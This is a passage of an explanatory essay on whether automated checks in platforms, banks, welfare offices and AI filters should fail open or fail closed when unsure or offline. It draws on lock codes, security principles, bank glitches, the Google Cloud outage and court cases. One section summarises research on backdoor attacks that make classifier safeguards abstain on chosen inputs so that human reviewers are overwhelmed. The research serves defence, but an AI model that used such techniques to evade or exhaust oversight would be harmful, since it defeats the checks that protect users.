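# Failing open or failing closed when an institution's AI is unsure or offline

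## What failing open and failing closed mean for an automated decision

When a check cannot reach a decision, it can fail open, which lets the case through, or fail closed, which blocks it. Engineers use these terms for locks, valves and firewalls. They apply equally well to the automated systems that platforms use to remove posts, banks use to stop payments, welfare offices use to hold back claims and websites use to turn visitors away. All of these systems sometimes fail to classify a case, or stop working, while somebody is waiting for the answer.

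An electric door lock is a simple example of the choice between failing open and failing closed, which the lock trade calls fail-safe and fail-secure. A fail-safe lock needs power to stay locked, and a fail-secure lock needs power to unlock, as Greene explains in *Fail safe vs. fail secure* (2018). When the power fails, the fail-safe lock opens and protects the people inside by letting them out, while the fail-secure lock stays locked and protects what the building holds. Axis Communications, in *Fail safe vs fail secure*, warns that "safe" here refers to the safety of people, so the fail-safe lock is the less secure of the two.

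The two aims conflict less often than this suggests, because entry and exit can usually be controlled separately. Both names describe whether the door is locked from the outside, and most products let people leave either way. An ordinary office door can therefore keep strangers out and let staff leave during the same power cut. According to iDigHardware's *FAQs about fail safe and fail secure* (2022), fail-secure locks are much more common where the lock only limits entry. The aims do conflict where a lock can also keep people in, as with electromagnetic locks, delayed-exit locks and the controlled exits of some health care facilities. Model building codes typically require these to unlock on a fire alarm or when the power fails.

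An automated decision fails open if it lets the post, payment or person through when the check cannot decide, and fails closed if it blocks them. The terms "fail-safe" and "fail-secure" instead describe the purpose, which is to protect people from injury or to keep the guarded thing guarded. The same purpose can require failing open or failing closed. A fire exit fails safe by opening, while the examples of safe failure in arc42, a reference collection on software quality, are a valve that closes, a brake that engages and a process that halts when the control signal disappears.

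The word "open" is confusing because in an electrical circuit it means that the contacts are apart and no current flows. Alarm.com's *Whats the difference between fail safe and fail secure* explains that a fail-secure lock uses a normally open circuit, so the door stays locked until the access controller completes the circuit. Programmers also use the electrical sense. Microsoft's *Circuit breaker* describes a component that stands in front of another service and counts its recent failures. When the count passes a set number, the component enters its "open" state and every request fails immediately. An open breaker therefore blocks every request, the opposite of a gate that fails open, so a specification has to state what gets through.

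### Low confidence, outage and silent failure

A check can end without a decision because the system has low confidence or because there is an outage. When confidence is low, the system works but cannot reliably classify a particular post or payment. A message may be a threat or a joke, and a purchase may have been made by a thief or by a customer on holiday. Some classifiers have a rule, known as a reject option, for declining to classify such cases and passing them on. In an outage, the system or the human review it depends on is unavailable for many cases at once. This can happen without a technical fault, as it did in 2020 when YouTube lost much of its human review because the pandemic sent reviewers home.

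The biggest difference between an unsure AI and an offline one is how much information the institution still has. When the AI is unsure, the institution has the case itself, a score, and often the account's history, and it can ask a human reviewer or the person concerned for more. In an outage, it may have nothing. The Universe of Discourse's *On failing open* (2009) gives the example of a login page that sends each password to a remote server for checking. If the server is down, the page cannot check the password but must still admit or refuse the user.

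During an outage, the institution has only what it knew beforehand, chiefly the base rate, which is the share of all cases that are harmful before any check. Cases the AI is unsure about lie near the line between harmful and harmless, so a fair number of them may be harmful, whereas an outage affects the usual mix of cases. If one in a hundred of those is harmful, failing closed during the outage blocks ninety-nine legitimate cases for each harmful one.

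Suppose that a platform checks ten million posts a day and cannot confidently classify one in 200. A four-hour outage leaves about 1.7 million posts unchecked. Low confidence affects only 50,000 posts a day, but that adds up to more than 18 million in a year. The rule for doubtful cases, which may have been one engineer's setting, therefore affects far more people than the outage, even though the outage looks more like an emergency.

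Engineers usually notice an outage because many requests fail at once, but a low score on one payment may be noticed only by the customer at the till, who sees a refusal and no reason. The Coder Cafe, a blog by an engineer at Google, says that a system that fails closed should explain why it rejected a request, and that one that fails open should not hide the fault that made it do so. The author works on a service that decides whether a machine may be rebooted. When the service cannot reach a critical source of information, it rejects the request.

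Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* describes the filter on Azure OpenAI, a cloud service for using OpenAI's models. The filter classifies prompts and answers by four kinds of harm and four levels of severity, and it returns an error if a prompt is at a blocked level. But if the filter is down or too slow on a single request, it fails open, and the request completes without filtering. The response then carries the usual success code, 200, along with an error object indicating that the contents were not filtered. A customer's program that reads only the code will treat unchecked text as checked, so Microsoft advises developers to look for the error object.

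Without that error object, the system fails silently, returning an answer that looks normal. It neither fails open nor fails closed, because both need a trigger and there is none. The system goes on admitting some people and refusing others on bad grounds. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, describe how this happened in their own software, which checks whether AI agents keep to written rules. Two parts of an earlier version stored the same fact in different formats, so a rule about personal data in an agent's output worked correctly when the software enforced it but came out false, with no error, when the software measured compliance. They write that two defects they caught while preparing the paper both gave "confidently wrong numbers rather than errors". These are the developers' own reports on one library, so they show how a silent failure can happen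 but not how common it is.

Getting a second opinion from another model helps less than one might hope, and agreement between two copies of the same model is weak evidence that either is right. Bhardwaj and colleagues ran two copies of one language model in sequence on 6,000 retail and financial tasks, some of which involved transaction limits and watchlist screening. At least one copy failed on 2,418 tasks, and both failed on 2,177 of those, or 90 percent. When the second model came from another company, the share was still about 79 percent. Some of the overlap may come from errors in the first model's output carrying over to the second, but failures were also correlated in set-ups where the models never saw each other's output.

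### Recording a decision that nobody made

Whether the gate fails open or closed, the institution also records the outcome, and a record that allows only "pass" or "violation" will be wrong when the check reached no verdict. Bhardwaj and colleagues therefore add a third state, "unevaluated", for these actions, which count as neither compliant nor a breach.

In a hypothetical example, a platform receives 1,000 posts. Its filter judges 900 of them and finds that 45, or 5 percent, broke the rules, but it is down for the other 100. If the platform failed open and logs those 100 as passes, the violation rate falls to 4.5 percent and the filter appears to have checked every post. If it failed closed and logs them as violations, the rate rises to 14.5 percent, and the users who wrote them have violations on their records for posts that nobody checked. Those records can outlast the outage by years.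 If a bank files payments declined during an outage as fraud and later trains its next model on those files, it will teach the model that these customers committed fraud.

The software that Bhardwaj and colleagues built arrives at 5 percent by leaving unevaluated actions out of the denominator. This is sound if those actions resemble the rest, but they may not. If a filter times out mostly on long posts, for example, long posts will be underrepresented in the statistics. To avoid misleading readers, a record should include the number of unevaluated cases next to the rate.

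### Who bears each error

A gate can wrongly block a legitimate post, payment or person, or it can miss a harmful one and let it through. Failing closed causes more wrongful blocks, and failing open causes more missed harms. Who suffers depends on what the gate protects.

| | Fail open | Fail closed | Who suffers a wrongful block | Who suffers a missed harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content moderation | The post stays up, or goes up unchecked | The post comes down, or waits unseen | The author, and readers who wanted or needed the post | The people whom the post attacks, deceives or exposes, and readers who come across it |
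| Fraud screening | The payment or benefit goes out | The payment stops, or the claim waits | The customer or claimant left without money, and the shop that loses the sale | Whoever bears the loss under the rules in force: account holder, bank, shop or taxpayer |
| Access control | The person gets in | The person stays out | The rightful user shut out of an account, building or service | Those whom the gate protects: other users, the owner of the data, or a child whom an age check should have kept out |

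In most of these cells, a missed harm falls on someone other than the person being checked. Age checks are the exception, since the child who gets in is also the one harmed. The institution appears in only one row, fraud screening, and even there it may be able to pass the loss on. The institution chooses whether the system fails open or closed, but other people bear much of the harm either way.

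The type of system alone does not settle the choice between failing open and failing closed. The Coder Cafe suggests that an online shop may do best to fail open, because availability matters most there, and that financial systems often fail closed. Zelinskie (2024), in *Understanding "Failed Open" and "Fail Closed" in Software Engineering*, also gives financial transactions as a case for failing closed. A card payment in an online shop fits both categories, so the advice conflicts. The categories also don't account for the size of the payment, the likelihood of fraud or who would bear the loss.

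### Why doing nothing is not neutral

When an institution's automated system cannot decide, doing nothing still has an effect, which depends on where the institution put the check. Inaction leaves a threat visible if a platform reviews posts after publication, but it silences the author if the platform holds posts for approval. Bhardwaj and colleagues make a related distinction between denying an action before it happens and withholding its result afterwards. Only denial beforehand can prevent something irreversible, such as a transfer of money that nobody can recall.

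A system can fail open or closed even if nobody chose which it should do. arc42 lists forgetting to define a safe state for a new component among the known faults of safe-state design. Zelinskie compares two programs. The first halts if the user lacks permission and otherwise continues, while the second continues only if the user has permission and otherwise halts. In his short example, they behave the same until somebody removes or breaks the line that halts the program. The first then admits everyone, while the second still admits only users with permission. A deliberate choice can also be undone later. As arc42 notes, operators who tire of false alarms override or disable the safeguard, and a system designed to fail closed then fails open.

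The idea that refusal is at least neutral comes from computer systems built to give out information. As Massacci explains in *Is ‘deny access’ a valid ‘fail-safe default’ principle for building security*, if such a system refuses Alice a file, she has the same information as before she asked, so the refusal has made nothing worse. He argues that this no longer holds once software controls things people depend on. In his example, from Lappeenranta in Finland, attackers flooded a heating system's internet connection with traffic, cutting the heaters off from their home server. The heaters kept rebooting to restore the link, and this loop, rather than the flood itself, shut off the heat. Residents spent a freezing week before the system was disconnected by hand and reconnected behind a firewall, which ended the loop.

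Failing closed can harm the person waiting for a decision. When an office's system holds back a benefit payment, a claimant who needs the money for rent is worse off, even though the office sees only a payment it has not yet made. The same is true of a customer who cannot reach her own bank account. Refusing a post is a less clear case, because the author keeps everything she had but may have no other way to reach the same readers. Failing open can also do harm, as when a customer loses her savings in a transfer that the bank could have stopped.

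There are four competing positions on what an institution should do when its automated system cannot decide. The first is to refuse, following Saltzer and Schroeder's (1975) principle that access should be denied unless it has been permitted. The second is to let people through, on the grounds that most of them are legitimate and a refusal can seriously harm them. The third is to choose for each kind of case by comparing the expected harm of wrongly refusing with that of wrongly allowing, based on how likely each error is and how much damage it does. The fourth is to offer a reduced service, such as a smaller payment, a post with limited reach or temporary access, until somebody can decide properly.

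## The case for refusing when the system cannot decide

The best-known argument for failing closed comes from the design of shared computers. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, set out eight principles for stopping people who use the same machine from reading or changing each other's files. One of these, which they credit to E. Glaser, is "fail-safe defaults". A system that follows it starts by giving nobody access and then lists the conditions for granting it. The alternative is to start by giving everybody access and then list the exceptions. (Their "fail-safe" keeps the files guarded, so it corresponds to what the lock trade calls fail-secure.)

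Saltzer and Schroeder prefer rules that list who is allowed in over rules that list who is barred, mainly because a faulty permission rule tends to refuse people and is soon noticed, while a faulty prohibition tends to admit people and may go unnoticed. Suppose an office keeps its payroll on a shared computer. If someone leaves a clerk off the list of people allowed to open the files, she can't do her job and calls the help desk the same morning. But if the system lists only the people who are barred, and someone leaves out a contractor, he can read everyone's salary and nobody has a reason to call. Ordinary work does not reveal this second kind of fault, because people seldom try to open files they don't need for their jobs.

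They also argue that designers of a large system will give some files too little thought, and that it is safer to deny access to those files by default. This argument applies well to AI. A classifier is often unsure of a case because its developers had few examples like it, as with a new kind of scam or a post in a language the training data barely covered. By the same reasoning, an institution that has never considered a type of case has no grounds for admitting it.

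Complete mediation, another of the eight principles, extends the argument to outages. It requires the system to check every access, including during start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance. Saltzer and Schroeder also distrust systems that save time by reusing the result of an earlier check, because the user's rights may have changed since.

Many AI checks have the design that the 1975 paper advises against. A moderation filter usually publishes everything except what it recognises as harmful, and a fraud model stops only the payments that look wrong. Under a permission rule, a platform would publish only what it had cleared. Such a rule works for a payroll, where the owner can name the dozen clerks allowed to use it, but no platform can list in advance the posts it will accept. It has to rely on a classifier to clear them, so it would refuse every post the classifier was unsure about.

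### What the argument assumes about complaints

A wrongful refusal comes to light quickly only if the person refused can complain and somebody who can fix the fault listens. Saltzer and Schroeder do not say who will notice the error. The payroll clerk has a help desk, a manager who can vouch for her and a job that stops until somebody lets her in. A stranger whom a website turns away may have no account from which to complain and may simply leave, so age and identity checks are a hard test of the assumption that wrongful refusals are quickly detected.

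Complaints are also harder to interpret when an unsure classifier causes them. If somebody leaves a whole department off a list, thirty people complain about the same thing on the same day, and the mistake is obvious. A classifier refuses people one at a time, for different reasons, and some of those refusals are correct. A thief whose payment fails may also ring the bank and claim to be the cardholder, so staff cannot treat a complaint as proof of a fault. They may take hundreds of calls without concluding that the threshold is wrong.

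The other half of the argument, that wrongful admissions go unnoticed, depends on what the system protects. Massacci points out that all but one of the examples in the paper's section on general principles concern access to information. Someone who copies a secret file leaves the original in place, so the owner may never find out. But stolen money shows up on a bank statement, and a threatening post has at least one reader who can report it. In such cases, a wrongful admission may be easier to notice than a wrongful refusal.

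Noticing a refusal immediately also does little good if there is no time to correct it. Massacci cites the Ethiopian Airlines crash of March 2019, in which faulty sensors misled the aircraft's anti-stall software. By his account, the pilots tried to override the software, and nine seconds later it denied the override and put the aircraft into a dive.

Saltzer and Schroeder call their principles warnings, not absolute rules. If a design departs from one, they want someone to check that the departure is harmless or accounted for. On this reading, whoever wants the system to fail open has the burden of proof, and an institution with good enough reasons can meet it.

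### Failing open as a software defect

MITRE's *CWE-636*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, classes failing open as a weakness in its own right. It covers products that respond to an error by falling back to the weakest encryption, the most permissive access rules, or another state that is less secure than the available alternatives. According to MITRE, designers usually do this to "fail functional", meaning that the product keeps running and costs less to support. Administrators may then believe that a protection is working when it is not.

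The entry's main example is a network switch, which normally uses a table of addresses to send each message only to the machine that should receive it. If the table overflows, some switches keep traffic flowing by sending every message to every machine, so an eavesdropper can read other people's messages by causing an overflow. MITRE suggests limiting how many entries any one connection can add, so that the other connections keep working normally and the switch as a whole need not fail open or closed.

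OWASP, a non-profit that publishes a widely used list of security risks in web applications, added a category for mishandling exceptional conditions to its 2025 edition. shoulder.dev's *Mishandling of Exceptional Conditions (A10:2025)* lists failing open among the category's 24 weaknesses, along with logical errors and improper error handling. The concern is older, since MITRE also files failing open (CWE-636) under a 2004 OWASP category on error handling. According to Secure Code Warrior's *New Risk Category on the OWASP Top Ten* (2025), an application that hits an error partway through a transaction should fail closed by undoing the whole transaction. If a bank transfer has left one account without reaching the other, this returns the money to the payer, who then has to try again.

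These lists are good guidance for a programmer whose login page has crashed, but less helpful to a bank with a doubtful payment. MITRE lists only one consequence for CWE-636, that somebody bypasses a protection, and does not consider how a refusal could harm the user. MITRE also notes that public examples were scarce as of January 2008, because design faults are hard to fix and people rarely report them. The entry is therefore better evidence of what security specialists think than of how much harm failing open has done. Massacci cites an even vaguer 2011 catalogue from the US Department of Homeland Security, which requires organisations to select an appropriate failure mode but gives no method for choosing one.

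### Harm that nobody can undo

One argument for refusing is that some harm cannot be undone, and the design of *PolicyGuard* (Park, Kim and Shim, 2026) reflects it. PolicyGuard checks the prompts that programmers send to AI coding assistants. Programmers paste error messages and settings into these prompts, sometimes along with passwords, customer records or unreleased plans. A language model reads each prompt before it reaches the assistant, compares it with a 106-line written policy, and answers "allow", "block" or "review". The design requires PolicyGuard to block the prompt if the model takes longer than ten seconds, the service is down, or the answer is garbled or contains no recognised decision.

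Park and colleagues chose this rule because a missed secret causes "irreversible data exposure", while a false alarm only inconveniences the programmer. This adds reversibility to the 1975 argument, which is mainly about which mistakes people notice. An institution that refuses a case now can still accept it later, but it cannot take back a password that has reached another company's server. If it expects to know more soon, refusing lets it wait and still decide either way.

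Refusing works only if waiting does little harm. A programmer whose prompt is refused knows what he pasted, so he can delete a password and send the prompt again a minute later. But a late benefit payment does not undo a tenant's eviction, and a flood warning is useless once the water has arrived. In such cases, a refusal may do permanent harm even if the institution can reverse it in its own records.

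In the main test, PolicyGuard blocked 355 of the 368 prompts it should have blocked, and wrongly blocked 17 of the 559 harmless ones, or 3 percent. But these figures do not measure the strict fail-closed rule, because the model's answer was not in the required format for 93 of the 927 prompts, and Park and colleagues used a fallback program to extract a decision instead of blocking those prompts. If badly formatted answers were equally common for harmless and sensitive prompts, the strict rule would have blocked about 56 harmless prompts for that reason alone, raising the share wrongly blocked from 3 percent to about 13 percent.

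With the same policy, about 15 percent of the answers from Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model, were in the wrong format, while two other models made no such errors. The number of prompts a system refuses by failing closed can therefore depend on how reliably its model follows the required format, which has little to do with how dangerous the prompts are.

Failing closed would also have done little about the 13 sensitive prompts that got through. The model probably cleared most of them with a well-formed answer, and a rule for timeouts and garbled answers does not catch a clear but wrong "allow". Llama 3.1 8B let through more than a third of the sensitive prompts.

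### Customers and attackers who learn that the check is down

Many checks exist because some people will try to get past them, and a gate that fails open gives those people a reason to cause a failure or wait for one. Saltzer and Schroeder observed that even when systematic attack cannot logically defeat a protection, an attacker can still wait for the hardware to fail, and nobody can reliably estimate how long that will take. Waiting gains the attacker nothing if the gate fails closed. If it fails open and people find out, some who would not otherwise have tried may do so, which raises the share of users trying to get past the check during the outage.

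If a platform publishes every post that its classifier is unsure about, people with prohibited material have a reason to make their posts hard to classify.

Two computer failures at banks show how quickly ordinary customers can exploit a system that fails open. The reports describe faults in general computer systems, not in AI, but the incentive to exploit them was the same.

On 16 March 2024, the state-owned Commercial Bank of Ethiopia began letting customers withdraw or transfer more money than they had. The country's central bank blamed a "routine system update and inspection", not a cyberattack, according to AP's *Ethiopia's biggest bank says it has recouped most of the cash lost*. Complete mediation requires the checks to stay on even during maintenance. News of the fault spread on social media, and university students withdrew much of the money. TRT Afrika's *Ethiopian bank recovers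 78pc of funds in system glitch* (2024) put the total at 801.4 million birr (around $14 million) across 25,761 customers. That is about 31,000 birr ($540) per customer.

By 26 March the bank had recovered 78 percent of the money, and AP reported that nearly 15,000 people had returned money voluntarily. The bank later said it had recovered 794.43 million birr, or 99.13 percent, according to APA News. These are the bank's own figures, and they don't show how the recovery affected customers. In late March, 567 customers still owed a total of 9.8 million birr, and Addis Standard reported that the bank planned to publish their names and bank details before turning to legal action. The bank's president said the 178 million birr then missing was not significant for the bank, but that failing to recover it would send "the wrong message". JURIST's *Rights groups urge Commercial Bank of Ethiopia to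 halt public shaming campaign* (2024) describes an open letter in which two rights groups, Access Now and the Center for Advancement of Rights and Democracy, asked the bank to stop.

Bank of Ireland had a similar failure on 15 August 2023. The Law Society of Ireland's *BoI services working again after outage* (2023) reports that the bank's app and online banking went down while cards and cash machines kept working. Some customers could withdraw more than they had. Fortune's *Social media frenzy about ‘free money’ at Bank of Ireland ATMs* (2023) reports that the bank confirmed a limit of €500 by card. Customers could also transfer money to other accounts. DW's *Bank of Ireland fixes 'free money' glitch after ATM rush* (2023) cites Irish media reports of withdrawals up to €1,000 over the balance. As the news spread on social media, queues formed at cash machines and the authorities sent police.

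Bank of Ireland said it would debit the money from customers' accounts. In posts quoted by Fortune (2023), it warned customers not to withdraw money if they were likely to become overdrawn, but acknowledged that they might be unable to check their balances. Because the outage hid balances while cash machines still paid out, a customer could have withdrawn €200 in good faith and ended up in debt. The bank did promise "no customer detriment in relation to interest", according to The Journal's *BOI suggests it won't charge interest to customers who withdrew extra cash* (2023).

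Both cases support the argument that people will exploit a gate that fails open, including many who would presumably never set out to rob a bank. The public noticed both failures within hours, so the cases do not support the idea that such failures go unnoticed. In Ethiopia, most of the money was recoverable, probably because the bank could tell whose account each withdrawal came from.

Saltzer and Schroeder call this alternative to prevention "compromise recording". If a system reliably records a breach, its owner may be able to limit the damage afterwards. They thought computer systems rarely used it because a clever attacker could erase the record. A customer at a cash machine cannot do that, so letting her withdraw a limited sum is a fairly small risk. But if a thief is using her card, the record leads to her rather than to him, and the case for refusing is stronger.

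Refusing everyone would also have harmed customers. At the end of June 2023, less than two months before the free-money failure in August, many of Bank of Ireland's online operations crashed for almost a day. The Irish Times (2023) reports that the bank extended its opening hours and worked over a weekend to help customers who had lost regular access to their money. The newspaper expected the August failure to embarrass the bank more, but that does not show it harmed customers more. If the cash machines had also refused everyone in August, people with enough money in their accounts could have used neither the app nor the machines.

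### Attackers who want the gate shut

An attacker can exploit a closed default too. If a website locks an account after five wrong passwords, anybody who knows the owner's username can lock her out. Saltzer and Schroeder list "unauthorized denial of use" as one of three kinds of security violation, alongside the unauthorised release and modification of information. They also note that sophisticated users of most systems knew at least one way to crash them. Similarly, the attack in the Finnish heating failure only cut a connection, and the heaters shut off the heat in response.

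AI systems that decline to answer when they are unsure can have the same weakness. Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2021), in *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors*, studied image classifiers with a safeguard that tries to prove that small changes to an image could not change the classifier's answer. If the proof fails, the system abstains and passes the case to a fallback, such as a simpler program or a human reviewer. They found that an attacker who could interfere with a model's training could make the system abstain on chosen inputs while it behaved normally on others. The share of answers the safeguard could guarantee fell by up to 95 percentage points on the attacker's inputs, and the existing defences they tried did little to help.

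The damage depends on the fallback. Let *a* be the share of cases in which the system abstains. If a simpler program handles those cases, Lorenz and colleagues give the average quality of the whole system as:

overall quality = (1 − *a*) × quality of the model + *a* × quality of the fallback

As *a* rises, the system becomes little better than its fallback. If human reviewers handle the cases instead, quality may hold up, but each review adds to the cost:

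average cost per case = cost of the model + *a* × cost of a review

Lorenz and colleagues estimate that a person takes roughly a thousand times as long as a model to classify a case. If a model takes one unit of time per case and a person takes 1,000, a system that abstains on 1 percent of cases averages 11 units per case. If an attacker pushes the abstention rate to 90 percent, the average rises to 901 units, about 80 times as much, and people have to review 90 times as many cases. No institution keeps that many spare reviewers, so most cases would wait, and the institution would again have to choose whether to let them through or block them in the meantime.

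One of their examples is an app store that sends a program to human reviewers when its malware scanner cannot give a reliable answer. An attacker who triggers enough of these reviews can exhaust the reviewers and stop honest developers from releasing updates. If the store published the waiting programs instead, the same attack could let malware through. The experiments used images of handwritten digits and traffic signs, so they show that such an attack can work but not that anyone has used it against an app store, a bank or a platform.

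On a social media platform, false reports from users can have the same effect as an attack on the model. Suppose a platform hides every reported post until a reviewer has checked it, and its reviewers can check 2,000 posts a day. A group that falsely reports 20,000 of its opponents' posts can keep some of them hidden for ten days, by which time the election they were about may be over. If the platform leaves reported posts up until review, the group silences nobody, but a genuine report of a threat may wait behind 20,000 false ones.

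How strongly the risk of attack favours refusing depends on what the attackers want. A thief wants a payment to go through and usually gains nothing if the bank refuses everyone, so the risk of fraud mostly favours failing closed. But a group that wants to silence its opponents benefits if a platform hides posts whenever it is unsure. The platform could still fail closed but limit how many posts any one group of accounts can hide before a reviewer looks at them, much as a network switch can limit how many addresses one connection can add to its table.

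## The case for letting people through when the system cannot decide

Most people waiting on a check have done nothing wrong, so a system that fails closed when the check goes down mainly stops innocent people. Those who favour failing open object to this for different reasons. The concern in building codes is that somebody will die behind a locked door. Engineers who run large computer services worry that one broken check will take everything else down with it. Judges and lawmakers have asked what an institution owes a person who is waiting for its decision.

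### Exit doors that unlock when the power fails

The International Building Code, a model code that local governments adopt and amend, has special rules for electric locks that can keep people in. iDigHardware's *Decoded* (2026) explains the rules in the 2024 edition. Where a motion sensor releases the lock, the door must unlock if the lock, the sensor or the locking system loses power. Some exit doors, such as those shops use to deter theft, open only 15 seconds after someone pushes them, but a power failure must end the delay.

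Electronics can also fail while the power is on. The International Code Council's *Doors in the means of egress* explains that a sensor-released door therefore needs a manual device, such as a push button, that cuts power to the lock directly. The button works even if the system that normally controls the lock has crashed.

Under these rules, doors unlock in every power cut, even though most happen without a fire, because a person trapped in a burning building may have only minutes to live. At the Cook County Administration Building in 2003, six people died because locked doors kept them in a smoke-filled stairwell, according to Campus Safety's *The Lowdown on Codes for Electrified Locks in Healthcare Facilities*. Those locks were mechanical, so the deaths show the danger of a locked exit but not of an electric lock that fails closed.

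Failing open has a drawback here too. Under the 2024 code, most stairway doors locked on the stair side must unlock if the power fails, so people can leave the stairs on another floor. A reader who had designed an office building told iDigHardware that this would be a "major security issue" for companies on different floors, and the reply confirmed that other tenants would have access. The unlocked doors must still stay latched, because a door that swings open cannot hold back a fire.

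The code makes an exception for some psychiatric and dementia units and for maternity wards with systems to prevent baby abductions. Doors there may stay locked in a power failure, though clinical staff must be able to open them. An unlocked door could put a confused patient or a newborn at risk, so failing closed can also protect lives.

The code is also somewhat unclear about when a lock counts as having lost power. Kuhn (2024), in *Fail safe or unlock upon loss of power*, asks whether the owner of a building with a generator or batteries may keep these doors locked during a power cut. The owner may if the rule only calls for a fail-safe lock, but the doors must unlock if it refers to the building's normal supply. A platform with a weaker backup classifier must similarly decide whether its rule for outages applies while the backup is running.

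This argument applies only when a refusal threatens someone's life or health. The code does not require a lock to release if it only keeps strangers out, because the people inside can already leave. A bank could use the same reasoning to approve a doubtful payment for insulin, but not one for a television.

### When a broken check stops the service it protects

On 12 June 2025, a faulty check disrupted much of Google Cloud, which many companies use to run their websites and apps. A program called Service Control checks that whoever sends a request to Google Cloud has permission and has not exceeded their quota, the amount of the service they may use. According to Google's incident report, reproduced in Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), Google added new quota checks on 29 May without the code needed to handle errors. The fault stayed hidden until 12 June, when Service Control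 received a policy update containing blank fields. Google's database copied the update around the world within seconds, and Service Control began crashing and restarting in every region.

Google's engineers found the cause within ten minutes and switched off the faulty part within 40. Recovery took up to two hours and 40 minutes in one large region, where so many copies of Service Control restarted at once that they overloaded the database. Ventrata's customers had trouble with checkouts and payments. *Widespread platform outage due to Google Cloud issues* (2025) shows that Persona, an identity-verification company, also went down, so businesses that relied on it had to decide what to do with people they could not verify.

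Some of Google's servers seem to have refused requests because they misread the blank fields. ThousandEyes' *Google Cloud Outage Analysis* (2025) found that Google could still identify its users but could not determine what they were allowed to do. The music service Spotify received a steady stream of "unauthorised" responses, which ThousandEyes attributes to servers reading a blank as "no permissions". Such a response would have looked like an ordinary refusal to the program receiving it. Cloudflare, which protects and delivers other companies' websites, also had trouble verifying permissions.

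Google plans to separate the functions of Service Control and make them fail open, so that it can keep serving requests if one check breaks. Its engineers had already done something similar by hand when they restored service by bypassing the faulty quota check, according to TrustLayer's *Google Cloud Major Outage*, which relays Google's first analysis.

Failing open makes sense for a quota. Most requests are presumably within their limits, so failing closed mainly stops legitimate ones. Google can also measure any excess use afterwards and charge for it, so stopping the service would do far more damage than letting a few customers use too much.

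A permission check is different because, if it failed open, a stranger could read or delete another company's files, and Google could not undo the disclosure. The same goes for password checks and for scans that stop malware from running. Google's report does not specify which checks should fail closed, but an operator can ask what someone could do during an hour without the check, and whether anyone could undo it. Even a quota may need a simple backup limit, because it can also stop one customer from overloading a shared service.

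Separating quota checks from permission checks is at least as important as making checks fail open. If one program handles both, a crash in the quota code also stops the permission check, and the operator must either let every request through or block them all. If they are separate, the quota check can fail open while the permission check fails closed.

The continuity argument applies to outages but gives little support for failing open when the AI is unsure about a particular case. If a bank's fraud model cannot classify one payment, the bank can stop that payment and still serve everyone else. Google's outage therefore does not justify a platform publishing every doubtful post.

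### What the institution owes people while it decides

An institution might fail open only to keep its own business running. But some legal rules give the person awaiting a decision a claim against the institution, either to a quick decision or to keep what she has until the decision is made.

In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the US Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a man who had shown the film *Revenge at Daybreak* at his Baltimore cinema without first submitting it to the state's censors. Maryland admitted that it would have licensed the film. The Court ruled for him because the law set no time limit for the censors and left the exhibitor to challenge a refusal in court. In the only reported case that showed how long a challenge took, the first ruling came after four months and the final one after six.

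Under *Freedman*, the censor must prove that the law does not protect the film. He has a short, fixed period to either license it or ask a court to stop it, and the court must then decide promptly. The film can stay off the screen in the meantime, so the system still fails closed, but only briefly. In a later case from Illinois, the US Supreme Court held that 50 to 57 days was too long for officials to take before going to court.

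The Court's reasoning also weakens Saltzer and Schroeder's argument that people soon notice wrongful refusals. A cinema owner may have too little at stake in one film to pay for a lawsuit, and a distributor can show it in another state instead, so few people may challenge the censor even if he is often wrong. Maryland's highest court had reversed the censors in all three reported cases, though these may not have been typical. The Court also thought a censor might be less responsive to free expression than a judge, because his job is to censor. A moderation team whose managers count only the harmful posts it removes may have the same bias.

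Two of the justices would have allowed no film censorship at all, no matter how quick the process. Maryland kept its censors but amended the law to put the burden of proof on them. According to a dissent in a later US Supreme Court case, the cost and delay of fighting a refusal would still deter people.

*Freedman* restrains governments, but a private platform could adopt a similar rule by publishing any held post after 24 hours unless a reviewer has rejected it. The rule would suit a film review better than a post about tonight's protest. The Court noted that cinemas schedule films well in advance and could submit them early, but people can rarely do that with posts about the news.

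In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court required a hearing before welfare payments stop, so recipients keep receiving money during the dispute. New York City had given recipients seven days' notice and a chance to object in writing, then stopped the aid if a senior official agreed with the caseworker. A recipient could have a hearing in person only afterwards, and would receive the missed payments if she won. Someone with no other income has nothing to live on while she waits, and the search for food and shelter leaves her less able to fight the decision. The Court also noted a concession at oral argument that hearings did not keep to the official time limits, so the wait could be long.

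The rule can cost the state more than it saves the recipients. Suppose an office wants to stop 100 monthly payments of $500 and is wrong about 20 of them. If it keeps paying everyone for a month while it holds hearings, it gives $40,000 to people who are not entitled to it. If it stops at once, it withholds only $10,000 from people who are entitled to it. The Court accepted that the state would probably never recover such overpayments. It gave more weight to the recipients' need, because a family can go hungry for lack of $500.

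In his dissent, Justice Black objected that the government would have to keep paying money it had never owed, even to people who had deliberately cheated. An office that finds it hard to stop payments may also become slower to start them, which would hurt new applicants. *Goldberg* did not help those applicants because it concerned people already receiving aid. The majority distinguished welfare recipients from government contractors and most others who lose a public entitlement. It also noted that officials may act first and hold a hearing later where the public is in danger, for example by seizing food unfit to eat.

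A third approach is to fail closed until a deadline, then fail open. The European Union's Services Directive (*Directive 2006/123/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2006) does this for many businesses that need official permission to operate. The authority must set a reasonable period for its decision and publish it in advance, and it can extend the period once if the case is complex. The business has to wait during that time, but under Article 13(4) it has permission if the authority has not replied by the end. Where this rule applies, the authority must tell the applicant about it when acknowledging the application.

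Countries can make other arrangements for overriding reasons of public interest, including the legitimate interests of third parties. The European Union also excluded financial services, health care, gambling and some social services from the directive, so the default does not apply in several fields where approving an unread application could do serious harm.

Deemed approval makes the authority bear some of the risk of its own delays, but an official who is short of time may refuse an application just to beat the deadline. Because the time limit starts only when the application is complete, he can also gain time by asking for more documents. A similar deadline on a platform would limit how long a group could hide its opponents' posts with false reports, but a scammer could flood the reviewers with cases until the deadline passed and his own posts went up unread.

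### Whether a missed harm is something the institution does

Many people who prefer failing open believe that doing harm is morally worse than allowing it. If a bank blocks an innocent customer, the bank harms her, but if it misses a theft, the thief does the harm and the bank only allows it. On this view, a bank should accept some thefts to avoid harming innocent people itself.

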